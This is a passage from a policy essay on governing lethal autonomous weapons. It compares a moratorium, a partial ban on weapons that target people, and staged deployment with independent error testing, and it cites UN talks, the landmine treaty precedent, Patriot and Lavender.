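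Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to extend talks a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Because no government has to change its plans for at least two years, the agreement will not prevent premature deployment during that time, or block weapons that would reduce harm.

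InfoCom also reported that some observers and former military officials think states should prepare to negotiate outside the convention. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines, which most of the world banned in a 1997 treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack. The main producers of autonomous weapons might likewise stay out of a treaty banning them, and some members might leave when they felt most threatened.

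### A moratorium, a ban or staged use

A moratorium would stop governments from using autonomous weapons until the weapons met an agreed condition. Heyns called for national moratoria in 2013, and Arkin supported one in 2015. If governments obeyed a moratorium, it would prevent premature deployment better than a legal review could, and it would block a useful weapon only until somebody had shown that it was useful. But states would have to agree on the condition and on who decides whether a weapon meets it. Inspectors would also struggle to detect cheating, because the same drone may wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, depending on its software and orders. A total moratorium would take away the automatic guns and missiles that protect ships and towns, unless states exempted them.

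A partial ban, such as the one the Red Cross proposes, avoids that last problem. Stop Killer Robots has a similar plan to ban weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews. Under either plan, militaries could still use interceptors and many weapons that attack vehicles. At present, a ban on targeting people would probably block few weapons that reduce harm, because no public test shows that a machine can match soldiers at that task. The UN human rights office adds that without a ban, armed groups and criminals could get such weapons more easily.

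If a machine one day identified fighters much better than soldiers do, the ban would start to cause avoidable deaths. States could reduce this risk by reviewing the ban every five years and requiring published comparisons between machines and aided soldiers before changing it. These steps would not satisfy Heyns, since his objection does not depend on error rates. A government that cares mainly about errors might accept a ban on these terms, because it would end only if the evidence changed.

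Under staged use, an army would give a weapon more autonomy only after it had performed well enough at the current stage. The army could start by flying the hypothetical drone unarmed and comparing its choices with soldiers' decisions. It could then arm the drone but require approval for every attack, and later let small groups of drones attack on their own over empty country. Before each stage, the army would set the error rate that would end the trial and limit how many drones could fly at once. It would return the drone to an earlier stage after a software update or a new enemy trick.

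Staged use is probably the best way to prevent premature deployment without blocking useful weapons, because nobody has to decide now how good machines will become. It also covers weapons already in service. Under such a rule, the US Army would have had to show that the Patriot could tell aircraft from missiles before letting crews rely on its automatic mode. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, Israeli commanders would have had to keep measuring its errors after they approved its lists.

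The army usually measures the error rate itself, which is a problem because it has a strong interest in the result. Interim approvals under Hegseth's memorandum are a kind of staged use, but they set a low standard and let operators use the equipment before the paperwork is finished. A stricter version would have testers outside the chain of command count the errors. Congress could also require the Pentagon to report every reduction in human checks, along with the error rate that justified it.
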